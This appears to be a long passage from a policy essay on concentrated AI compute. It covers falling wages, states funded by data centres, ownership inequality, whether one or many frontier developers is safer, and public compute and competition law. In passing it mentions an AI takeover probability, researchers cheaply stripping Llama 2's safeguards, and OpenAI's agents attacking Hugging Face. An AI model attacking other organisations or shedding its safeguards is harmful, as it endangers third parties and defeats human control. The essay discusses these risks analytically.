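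Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and voters can work against people as well as for them, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. The state may therefore fail to correct the economy, or voters to correct the state. A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people come to rely on it for income just as it stops needing their taxes.

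People could lose influence even if ownership of compute were widely spread, because a million small owners of data centres could replace workers just as thoroughly as five large ones. But concentration makes it easier for owners to influence the state. A new rule that would cost the industry $1 billion gives five equal-sized companies good reason to hire lobbyists, since each would lose $200 million, whereas a million equal-sized owners would lose $1,000 each and probably do nothing. With concentration, a few companies' models also pass on a larger share of what people read and watch.

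### Wages at the price of compute

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and AI can do the same work for $2 of compute, about the price of renting one H100 for an hour. On the brain-based estimate, the compute would cost about $6.70. If the results are equally good, no employer will pay a person much more than the AI costs. How quickly pay falls, and who gets the $28 difference in the $2 example, depends on the supply of compute and on competition between its sellers.

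| | Price of an hour of AI work | Most a person can earn for it | Margin for owners of compute | Customers' saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute too scarce to replace many bookkeepers | $30 | $30 | $28 | $0 |
| Plentiful compute, one seller charging $20 | $20 | $20 | $18 | $10 |
| Plentiful compute, many competing sellers | $2 | $2 | $0 | $28 |

Many economists would expect competition to pass most of the gains to customers, and the last row of the table supports this. Noah Smith once wondered on his blog, Noahpinion, whether AI would become a vital business with thin margins, like solar power or airlines. But competition doesn't protect pay for work that AI can do. A bookkeeper earns more when compute is scarce or when one company overcharges for it, so breaking up a compute monopoly would make that pay fall faster.

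At $2 an hour, the bookkeeper would earn $4,000 in a 2,000-hour year. Cheaper goods would make up for some of the loss. Suppose half the cost of what she buys is labour that AI can replace just as cheaply, and the other half is land, energy and materials whose prices don't change. Her living costs would fall to about 53% of their previous level and her pay to about 7%, so an hour's work would buy roughly an eighth of what it used to. If such labour made up the whole cost, her pay would buy as much as before.

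Land and energy therefore matter a great deal. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites Matthew Barnett's argument that inputs in fixed supply can take an ever larger share of income as everything else multiplies. He adds that competition could push wages below what a person needs to live, because AI doesn't need food. Even in the table's last row, the remaining $2 goes to the suppliers of the data centre's chips, electricity and land.

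### Jobs that stay human

Pay falls to the cost of compute only for work that AI can do. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain why earlier machines raised wages instead. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers become plentiful, hands become more valuable. Owners of capital, which includes everything productive except labour, have received only 20% to 40% of income in developed countries. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not easily replaced labour in the American economy.

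If people remain essential for some important goods and services, labour's share of income could even rise. A hospital might use AI for diagnosis and paperwork but still need a nurse at each bedside. If the savings let it treat five times as many patients, it would need about five times as many nurses and have to pay enough to attract them.

Trammell and Patel nevertheless expect AI and robots to remove this bottleneck eventually. Studies of past machines can't settle whether this will happen, because no past machine could do nearly everything a worker does. Early wage data may not settle it either. In a model by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so a few years of rising pay would be weak evidence that people will keep their economic importance. In another version of the model, some tasks can't be automated, and wages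 fall sharply and later recover.

Some jobs may survive because customers prefer a person. Most parents, for example, would rather have a human teacher look after their children all day, however good the software is. But Drago and Laine argue that someone still has to pay the teacher, and that governments and companies will have less reason to fund schools if education no longer makes people productive.

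Parents could pay teachers themselves, but only if they had another source of income. A village where everyone earns a living by teaching everyone else's children still has to buy food and electricity from outside. People can pass income to one another through jobs that stay human, but the total depends on how much of the income from AI reaches them.

### A state that lives off data centres

Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the loss of incentive to look after ordinary people. In their view, governments and large companies have this incentive because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. AI could remove the first reason and weaken the second.

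AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to fund schools. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and spends $1 billion on schools that raise its citizens' pay by $5 billion over their careers. It collects $1.5 billion in extra tax. If AI cuts the market value of those skills to a fifteenth, the same schooling raises pay by about $330 million and the government collects about $100 million. It may still fund the schools because voters want them, but it would raise more money by spending the $1 billion on power lines for a data centre.

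The closest existing cases are states that depend on oil or mineral revenue. Drago and Laine put resource revenue at about 75% of state income in Saudi Arabia and about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the average OECD country, all corporate taxes together supplied only 11.5% of state revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching this corporate tax share. The curse is taking hold if taxes on AI companies and their customers start to supply a share of revenue similar to that of oil in Saudi Arabia.

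Resource money doesn't always have the same effect. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had natural resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and had each been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that Gulf rulers built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

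Norway is a hopeful example, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen and a population among the best-off in the world. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and a 2019 study of oil discoveries found that countries with fairly strong democracies generally avoided the political damage oil can cause. This counts against the intelligence curse, since the United States, which has the most AI compute, has long been a democracy.

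But Norway doesn't fully test the argument. Oil brings in only about 30% of its government's revenue, so the state still depends on citizens who work and pay taxes. Even Saudi Arabia needs people to run its ministries and police its streets, and its rulers know that the oil will run out. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace many of those people as well, and a government can't use up AI as it can an oilfield.

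Ball describes the same change as the end of a bargain. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that the modern state emerged from long negotiation between the owners of capital, the holders of political power and the people. He cites David Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them. He writes that businesses and interest groups, like individuals, worry about losing their influence. Ball published the essay on OpenAI's blog but wrote only for himself. OpenAI could be one of the taxpayers on which the state would depend after this change.

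Those taxpayers would gain influence as citizens lost it. If five companies paid 40% of a government's revenue in equal parts, the departure of any one of them would cut that revenue by 8%. Trammell and Patel show how quickly capital could shift between countries. Suppose an investor with equal holdings in two countries puts all new money into the one with the lower tax. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At a 100% return, which they consider imaginable in an automated economy, this would take less than a year.

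### Would owning a share be enough?

If the income from AI goes to owners, making everyone an owner could spread it more widely, but ownership today is very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 42% of Americans own no shares. Many families' main asset is a house, which doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Small investors also can't easily buy into private companies, whose portion of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

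Giving everyone an equal share once would help only for a while. If capital grew by 20% a year, a family that reinvested everything it earned would have nearly 14 times as much after 30 years as one that spent half its earnings. In the past, growth in capital limited such gaps by lowering returns and raising wages. Trammell and Patel think this would stop once machines fully replaced labour, and that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would then be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

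Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, treats this as two claims, that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that such a tax is the only remedy if it does. He says the debate also mixes up how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax. Who pays matters a great deal for data centres, because owners who can build in another country may stop building in the taxed one until local prices rise enough to cover the tax, and local customers then pay most of it.

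Redistribution could get easier in one respect. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they work hard and start businesses. Trammell and Patel point out that a fully automated economy would no longer need this incentive, and that voters tend to regard inherited capital as less deserved than wages. They expect democracies to be able to redistribute more than they do now, if they remain democracies and can stop capital from moving abroad. Drago and Laine are less optimistic, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind countries that didn't.

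Even perfect redistribution could leave people with income but little influence. When nurses strike, the hospital has to close wards, but when a small shareholder objects to how a company uses its data centres, she can only vote her few shares or sell them, and the data centres run as before. Her dividends also depend on courts enforcing her claim to them. If the state no longer needs her, her shares are what Ball, borrowing from James Madison, calls a "parchment barrier", a right that exists only on paper.

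Large owners can lose influence too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocrats had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' land remained valuable, but other people made the decisions that mattered.

Owners would keep more influence if they could decide what their own chips did. At present, an equal division would give each person very little computing power to direct. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 are about one for every 400 people. On the brain-based estimate, one AI worker needs 3.3 H100e, so around 1,300 people would have to share each worker. The stock would have to grow more than a thousandfold for each person to have their own AI worker.

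Trammell and Patel argue that people without a productive role need not lose their political power. They say power can also come from the ability to destroy, which many people may keep even if few are needed for production. They compare political power to physical fitness, which was once a by-product of work and which people now get by going to the gym. A society could likewise choose to keep power widely shared. But sharing power, unlike going to the gym, requires the agreement of those who could keep it for themselves. A population that relied on threats of destruction would also live with the danger that makes Ball oppose spreading power too widely.

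Spreading ownership of compute would therefore do a lot to prevent poverty and would help somewhat to prevent power concentration. But it wouldn't prevent disempowerment unless people also kept some means of enforcing their claims.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios, such as the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. As AI spreads, people lose influence, which lets AI spread further. He thinks a realistic account also needs feedback in the other direction, because people who see a threat organise against it. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers whose jobs AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.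 American screenwriters have already gone on strike, partly to demand rules on how AI is used.

Jedlička also objects to the assumption that AI will spread similarly everywhere, because the European Union has stronger employment protection than the United States and China's government has tighter control over its companies. Resistance might start before the technology is ready. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point where the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

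Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of this critique in the original paper. They expect people to resist, but they think that companies and countries that hold back on AI will lose ground to those that don't. If so, the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. They also expect AI surveillance to let governments break up protests before they grow. Neither point shows that resistance will fail, and the critique is fair in that Kulveit and colleagues write little about how unions, parties or protest movements might succeed.

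Its historical examples are less reassuring, though. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed good scripts and only people could write them. If AI could write scripts audiences liked as much, a strike would cost the studios very little. Organised resistance therefore seems likely to change the path towards an automated economy, but much less likely to work once that economy exists. Jedlička also allows that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacked.

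People in poor countries could also end up much worse off. These countries have been catching up with rich ones by putting underused labour to work with imported equipment, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working when labour loses its value. Natural resources are a poor substitute, since they earn only about 5% of the world's income. American voters and unions can put pressure on a government with authority over the companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Someone in Nigeria or Bangladesh who loses her job has no vote in the United States, and her own government may have no data centres to tax.

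## Whether fewer or more holders of compute is safer

Spreading out compute seems the obvious remedy if its concentration endangers other people's power, but many people who fear AI accidents and terrorism want fewer organisations to have the strongest systems. People debating this often fail to distinguish between how many organisations own the chips, how many develop frontier models, and how many people can use strong AI.

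The numbers of AI developers, chip owners and users can each change while the others stay the same. A national project could train the only frontier model and license it to thousands of companies. In June 2026, customers lost access to Anthropic's two most capable models when an American export control order took them offline, although the number of developers and chip owners hadn't changed. The models were still offline ten days later, according to Prabhakar's *The Growth Architecture Weekly AI Memo* (2026).

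Having many chip owners doesn't ensure many developers. Gonka is a network that pools chips from independent owners, and its founders say in a commentary for Fortune (2026) that it makes the hyperscalers optional. But they designed it for inference, which means running models that are already trained, so it could add owners and users without adding any frontier developers.

### Why governments can control compute

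Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that four properties of compute make it easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, namely data, algorithms and skilled people.

Frontier AI needs machines that are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage and cooling, and its builder needs permits and a large supply of power. Satellite images reveal most such sites, though an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial building. Finding a site doesn't show which models run there, so a government would also need reports from the operator.

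Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people can't use the same computing power at the same time. Published algorithms and models are harder to control because anyone can copy them. The American government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

An inspector can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and connections, so a law can set a numerical threshold for it. Nobody has a comparable measure of researchers' talent.

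The supply chain for AI compute is concentrated. Each dual-use good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on one company. A government with authority over that company can influence every buyer further down the chain.

These properties let governments see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets chips and cut off those who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues think controls on deployment alone would come too late for the worst risks, because a thief can run a stolen model on a few chips and a developer can cause harm with a model it uses only internally.

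None of this requires a small number of developers. A government could monitor fifty large data centres with fifty owners almost as well as fifty with five owners, and TSMC would still make the chips. The argument supports keeping the bottleneck in chip manufacturing and preferring large sites to scattered ones, but it gives much less reason to want only one or two companies training models.

Controlling compute also covers only AI that needs a lot of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A similarly small model that helped design pathogens could escape notice. Sastry and colleagues also warn that central control of compute could help a government suppress dissent, since the government could cut off a critic's access to compute as easily as a reckless developer's.

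### What a small group can do more easily

A small group of developers may find it easier to agree on a slower pace because fewer pairs of companies have to trust each other. Five companies form ten pairs, while twenty form 190. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for a slower pace. Dario Amodei then published an essay, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed within days, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Fifty chief executives would probably not have responded so quickly.

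Backing an essay costs much less than slowing down. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of that, so it would owe more than $400 billion even if it paused. Competition law is also an obstacle because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. A Townhall column reports that the industry has asked for an exemption, which it calls dubious.

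Members of a small group must also be able to tell whether the others are keeping their word. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies find it harder to sustain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden.

Security is a better argument for having few developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report's finding that it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing models unless governments help. Suppose five developers each face an independent 10% chance of theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project would be safer as long as its risk stayed below that. But it would be a more valuable target, and spies could concentrate on it instead of dividing their efforts among five.

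### What rivals can do for one another

Competing developers have the expertise to find faults in one another's systems and a commercial reason to publicise them. They may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. If a developer has no competitors and its leaders make a bad decision about a model, nobody outside will have a comparable model with which to show that the decision was bad.

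In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) add a mathematical argument for variety. Most of them work for Martian, a company that routes questions to different AI models, so they have an interest in there being many models. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is right more often than not. For example, if five developers each independently have an 80% chance of judging correctly whether a kind of model is safe, the majority will be right 94% of the time.

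Having several developers judge whether a model is safe to release helps if the majority decides. But if any one of five developers can release the model alone, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Having many holders of compute is therefore safer for harms that require most of them to cooperate or stand aside, such as a coup, but riskier for harms that one can cause alone, such as releasing a model that helps people make a pathogen.

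Both calculations assume that errors are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failures can become correlated if institutions share models or infrastructure. Developers share hardware, much of it designed by Nvidia. If they also train on much the same text, copy one another's answers and use the same tests, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the five developers would be right or wrong together, and their majority would be right only 80% of the time.

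### One Western AGI project

The American government could centralise AGI development without nationalising a company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and facilities needed for national defence. A president might use it to claim most of the country's AI compute, which would effectively ban frontier training elsewhere. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

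Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines three possible effects of the West having one AGI project instead of several.

Merging Western AI developers into a single project would reduce racing among them, though teams inside the project could still compete. Regulation might achieve much of this without a merger. The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and pooling its compute gains it another six. It could then pause for up to 18 months without losing its lead. But if China centralised in response and gained nine months, the American lead would shrink to nine months. Bureaucracy and reduced innovation could shrink it further. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause.

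A single AI project would have fewer systems to secure and more government help securing them, but it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. A government could also provide or require strong security at several companies. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but is unsure whether that would outweigh attackers' stronger motivation.

A single AI project would be more powerful than any of the companies it replaced, because it would have more resources and no domestic rival able to expose its malpractice. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse access to AI. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Its designers could constrain it with a board, limits on lobbying and a duty to license models to private companies. But whereas a company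 in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, a government could abandon these rules once the project was powerful.

Forethought considers the overall effect of centralisation very unclear. Its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, and it thinks how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

This verdict depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose that centralising would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a tenth but add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. It would prevent one point of takeover risk if the chance of takeover were otherwise 10%, and five points if it were 50%, which is close to Paul Christiano's estimate for careless development. If the two outcomes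 are equally bad, centralising would reduce the total risk only if the chance of takeover were otherwise above 30%.

The case for a single project also depends partly on the assumption that other countries are racing to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this assumption. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that a race could lead to war, partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its strength. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a group including Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft says that even the prospect of a decisive advantage could cause international conflict. The group wants governments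 to oversee automated AI research and be able to slow it down, which they could do without merging the companies.

Forethought argues that centralisation is avoidable, though some people think frontier AI will become too expensive for more than one project. It says that two projects can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, and that a government can work closely with several contractors, as it does in defence.

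### Open models as a check on power

Open-weight models increase the number of users more than the number of frontier developers. They serve as a check on power mainly because no company or government can remotely switch off every copy. Prabhakar reports that after the June 2026 order, Canada's prime minister urged allies to diversify and the European Union funded its own open-source model. An open model also limits how much a closed developer can charge and gives customers an alternative if that developer refuses to serve them.

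Konwinski argues that openness improves safety too, because researchers in medicine and aviation made progress by openly challenging one another's assumptions. He compares AI with the early internet, whose designers chose open protocols although large telecom companies had reasons to prefer closed ones. He objects to closed development partly because he thinks even well-meaning executives shouldn't assume they are entitled to decide who can work on frontier AI.

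A developer can't take back a published model or rely on the model's safeguards to survive. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one chip, even though Meta had invested in safety testing. The altered model answered most requests for harmful information. If one person in a million would use AI to attempt mass murder, a model with 100 million users would reach about 100 such people. Most would probably fail for lack of materials or skill, but a capable enough model might supply the skill.

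The internet is an incomplete comparison because open protocols, though they helped criminals as well as entrepreneurs, did not provide instructions for making a pathogen. Konwinski acknowledges the danger of misuse and rejects the view that AI should be open whatever the risk.

The two arguments mostly concern different capabilities. People need strong general models to compete with a company or understand a government's decisions, but very few need help with virology. A developer could remove a model's most dangerous knowledge before publishing it, if users can't easily undo the removal. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the largest, most governable clusters to develop defences before dangerous capabilities become cheap enough for anyone to have. Open models are only about four months behind, so there may not be much time for this.

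Open models are also a weaker check on someone with far more compute, who can run many more copies of the same model.

### Five equal developers who race

Suppose five developers have equal compute and equally good researchers, and each wants to reach AGI first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analyse such a race in *Racing to the precipice*. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

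score = capability − safety

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 above the runner-up's, and neither sees any value in the other's victory. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing just under 0.3. It would rather win with a nearly 30% chance of avoiding disaster than lose. The leader is secure only if it cuts its own safety to 0.2, the size of its lead. More generally, when the teams know one another's capabilities:

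winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

In the model, enmity is the fraction of the prize's value that a team thinks it loses if another team wins safely. If capabilities are spread randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the top team's average lead over the second is 1 ÷ (n + 1) for n teams, and the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If all the teams are equally capable, the lead is zero and disaster is certain, whether there are two teams or five. The model therefore supports having one clear leader more strongly than it supports going from five developers to two.

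*Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that developers may compete less if they learn that they are far apart in the race, but may cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. An audit revealing that five developers were evenly matched could therefore intensify the race unless it also checked their safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

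These models leave out the possibility that rivals expose a reckless developer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that customers discover a developer's unsafe methods and abandon that developer. In a simplified version, developers share the market in proportion to their speed, and a developer that ignores safety doubles its speed.

| | Two developers | Five developers |
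|---|---|---|
| Market share if all are careful | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Share of one that ignores safety | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of exposure needed to deter it | 25% | 40% |
| Chance needed from each rival, if independent | 25% | 12% |

With five developers, cheating is more tempting but more rivals are watching, so each needs only about half the chance of catching a cheat for mutual checking to work. But rivals can't check models that a developer uses only internally, and exposing a cheat after a catastrophe doesn't help. Five racing developers therefore need auditors with access to internal models, or a government that can hold them all to the same safety rules.

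The race may also become less safe as soon as one of the five falls behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often. Real developers have both more to lose and more to gain than those participants did.

### A public project under a new government

A democratic government could build the single project with good safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block new training, as well as protected channels for whistleblowers, clear conditions for a pause, and plans for responding to an internal power grab. But even if the project has these safeguards, avoids the race and makes no serious mistakes, voters could elect a leader ten years later who wants to rule without limits.

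The new leader inherits the country's best AI and the chips to run it. A loyal legislature could repeal the board's powers, and AI workers could replace employees who refused orders. The earlier success makes matters worse, because no domestic rival has comparable systems to help the opposition.

Even a small annual risk adds up. If a government has a 2% chance of turning authoritarian each year, the chance that it does so is about 10% within five years and 33% within 20. A temporary project would therefore be safer than a permanent one, but a government that had spent years gaining such an advantage might not want to give it up.

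Five private American developers would offer less protection than their number suggests, because the same president could use the Defense Production Act against all of them. The June order shows how quickly one decision can take models away from users. Still, the president would have to coerce five companies instead of taking charge of one project, and the companies' staff and customers might notice. Spreading developers and data centres across several democracies would protect more, and a project shared between countries might offer similar protection.

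Forethought suggests a smaller public project that would only train and test base models, then share models close to the frontier with private companies. Many businesses could then adapt and sell strong AI. But a new government could stop sharing the models, so this design protects the public only while companies can train or run good alternatives of their own.

Either case could lead to irreversible harm, but the race leaves more chances to prevent it. A government outside the race can impose safety rules on the five developers and, if that fails, merge them. Once an authoritarian government controls the only project, nobody in the country can correct it. Several regulated developers therefore look safer than a single project, provided that a government can regulate them before one makes a catastrophic mistake. If it can't, the case for merging them becomes much stronger.

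### Evidence that would favour each side

| What to watch | Would favour fewer | Would favour more |
|---|---|---|
| Developers: keeping AI under control | It takes years of extra work that no company will do while racing | Ordinary regulation gives developers enough time |
| Developers: scrutiny | Serious faults come to light only after accidents | Rivals and auditors find them first |
| Developers: variety | Different companies' models fail in the same ways | They fail in different ways |
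| Developers: theft | States steal models despite government help | Several companies keep them out |
| Users: mass harm | Attackers gain more from new models than defenders do | Defenders repair weaknesses first |

Researchers could start collecting some of this evidence now. To measure variety, they could give every leading model the same difficult safety tests and compare which tests each model fails. If two models each fail 10% of the tests and their errors are independent, about 1% of the tests should defeat both. If the overlap is near 10%, the second model adds almost no protection.

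Nobody can observe how China would respond to a single American AI project until the United States begins one, and by then the decision might be difficult to reverse. A government could first learn something from smaller steps, such as providing security for several companies and seeing whether thefts fall.

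## What governance proposals would change

Most proposals for dealing with concentrated compute address only one premise of the argument. Some would spread the chips among more owners, or give more people access to the AI that runs on them. Others would limit what developers may do with their compute, or share profits and votes more widely. The proposals are at very different stages. For example, the European Union has opened bidding for public data centres, while a limit on any one company's share of compute is still only an idea.

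### Public compute

A government can pay for compute for people who couldn't otherwise afford it. The United States does this through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers time on computers that universities, agencies and companies provide. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) says NAIRR has supported over 800 projects since 2024, with help from more than 25 private partners. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that NSF is spending $35 million over five years on a centre to turn NAIRR from a pilot into a permanent service.

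The amounts of compute are small. NSF announced that one cloud company, Voltage Park, had promised the NAIRR pilot a million H100-hours. That is about an eleventh of what a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs, and OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done that much computing in 34 minutes. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts NAIRR's total capacity at about 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second but doesn't give the numerical precision, so the figure could mean about 1,900 H100s at 8-bit precision or 56,000 at the 64-bit precision that supercomputing centres traditionally quote.

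In July 2026 the European Union invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres for start-ups, universities, public authorities and industry. Each should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Євросоюз виділяє 10 млрд євро на створення семи потужних AI-гігафабрик*.

| Public programme | Compute (H100e) | Compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million at the end of 2025 |
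|---|---|---|
| Voltage Park's gift, spread over a year | 114 | 0.007% |
| All of NAIRR | 1,900–56,000 | 0.1–3% |
| Seven gigafactories with H100-class chips | 700,000 | 40% |
| Seven gigafactories with chips 2.3 times as fast | 1.6 million | 92% |

The last two rows may be too generous. Libertatea's *Fabricile AI ale Europei primesc undă verde* describes a looser rule for the four smaller sites, which have to match Europe's strongest existing AI Factory at first and triple that capacity later. OpenAI also keeps growing. If it only doubled its compute each year until the sites opened at the end of 2028, all seven sites together would have 5% to 12% as much compute as OpenAI.

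Money is a bigger worry. The plan calls for €10 billion of public funds, half of it from the EU, and at least €20 billion from companies. According to Qazinform's *EU opens race to build next generation AI Gigafactories*, the EU would provide up to €1 billion in a first phase and €4 billion in a second. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that only the first billion is available, because the rest depends on an EU budget for 2028–2034 that politicians haven't agreed on. The subsidy also covers only a third of the cost of the chips, and none of the cost of buildings, electricity or staff.

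Companies have been slow to bid. Brussels moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The smaller sites have until 4 February 2027, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. In November several consortia were preparing bids, including one formed by Telia, Nokia and three other companies, but Deutsche Telekom was still wary of the economics. Fakti's industry sources say that few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. These sources estimate that current demand is about 30% training and 70% inference, but the tender divides capacity equally between the two.

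Public compute could greatly help researchers who study open-weight models and small companies that want to adapt them. It would do much less to create new frontier developers, and it would not change Europe's dependence on chip suppliers. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips would still be American.

### Competition law, separation and share limits

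Competition authorities can block mergers and sue dominant companies that shut out rivals. Wheeler wants regulators to act before a crash lets the largest firms absorb the others. The FTC and its British counterpart have examined partnerships between cloud companies and developers, but neither has undone one.

Lawsuits may be too slow for this industry. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ruled on remedies in September 2025. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, it would grow more than 200-fold during a case of that length.

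Competition law deals with markets, but a company that keeps its AI workers for its own projects isn't selling their labour. American courts seldom force a company to supply others. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* cites Verizon v. Trinko, a 2004 case in which the Supreme Court warned that heavy intervention could discourage investment. Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient, and would add public research capacity and interoperability, which lets customers move their work between providers.

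A stronger remedy would stop companies that own clouds from also developing frontier models. Legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed structural separation for parts of the AI industry in 2024, and Forethought recommends "vertical disintegration" to spread decisions among more companies. Separation would affect Google most, because it could no longer give DeepMind chips from its search and advertising businesses. It would change little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which already rent compute. The five hyperscalers would still own the 71% of world compute that Epoch AI attributes to them.

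A ban on cloud providers owning AI developers would leave a loophole if it ignored shareholdings such as Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. An American railway law had the same loophole. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they couldn't favour their own coal over a competitor's. Three years later the Supreme Court let them carry coal from companies in which they only held shares.

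A share limit would cap the fraction of compute that one actor may own or use. The closest example was a US export rule from January 2025, which barred some cloud companies from putting more than 7% of their AI compute in any one country outside a group of close allies. The rule limited where companies could build but not how much, and the Trump administration dropped it before they had to comply.

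The effect of a limit on a company's share of AI compute depends on whether the regulator counts compute used or compute owned. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a 20% limit on use would have restricted no developer. The same limit on ownership would have restricted Google, which owned about a quarter. If OpenAI's share grew by a third each year from 11%, it would reach 20% early in 2028.

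A company near a limit on computing power could rent more chips through affiliates, so the regulator would have to find out who controls each chip. The limit would also stop a popular developer from serving more customers. Limiting the compute that a developer keeps for its own projects would make more sense, because that is closer to the danger.

### Selling internal models and splitting government contracts

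Cotra would require AI companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally. This would directly address exclusive access, because a developer couldn't spend a year working with a system that nobody else had. The rule would almost certainly need new legislation.

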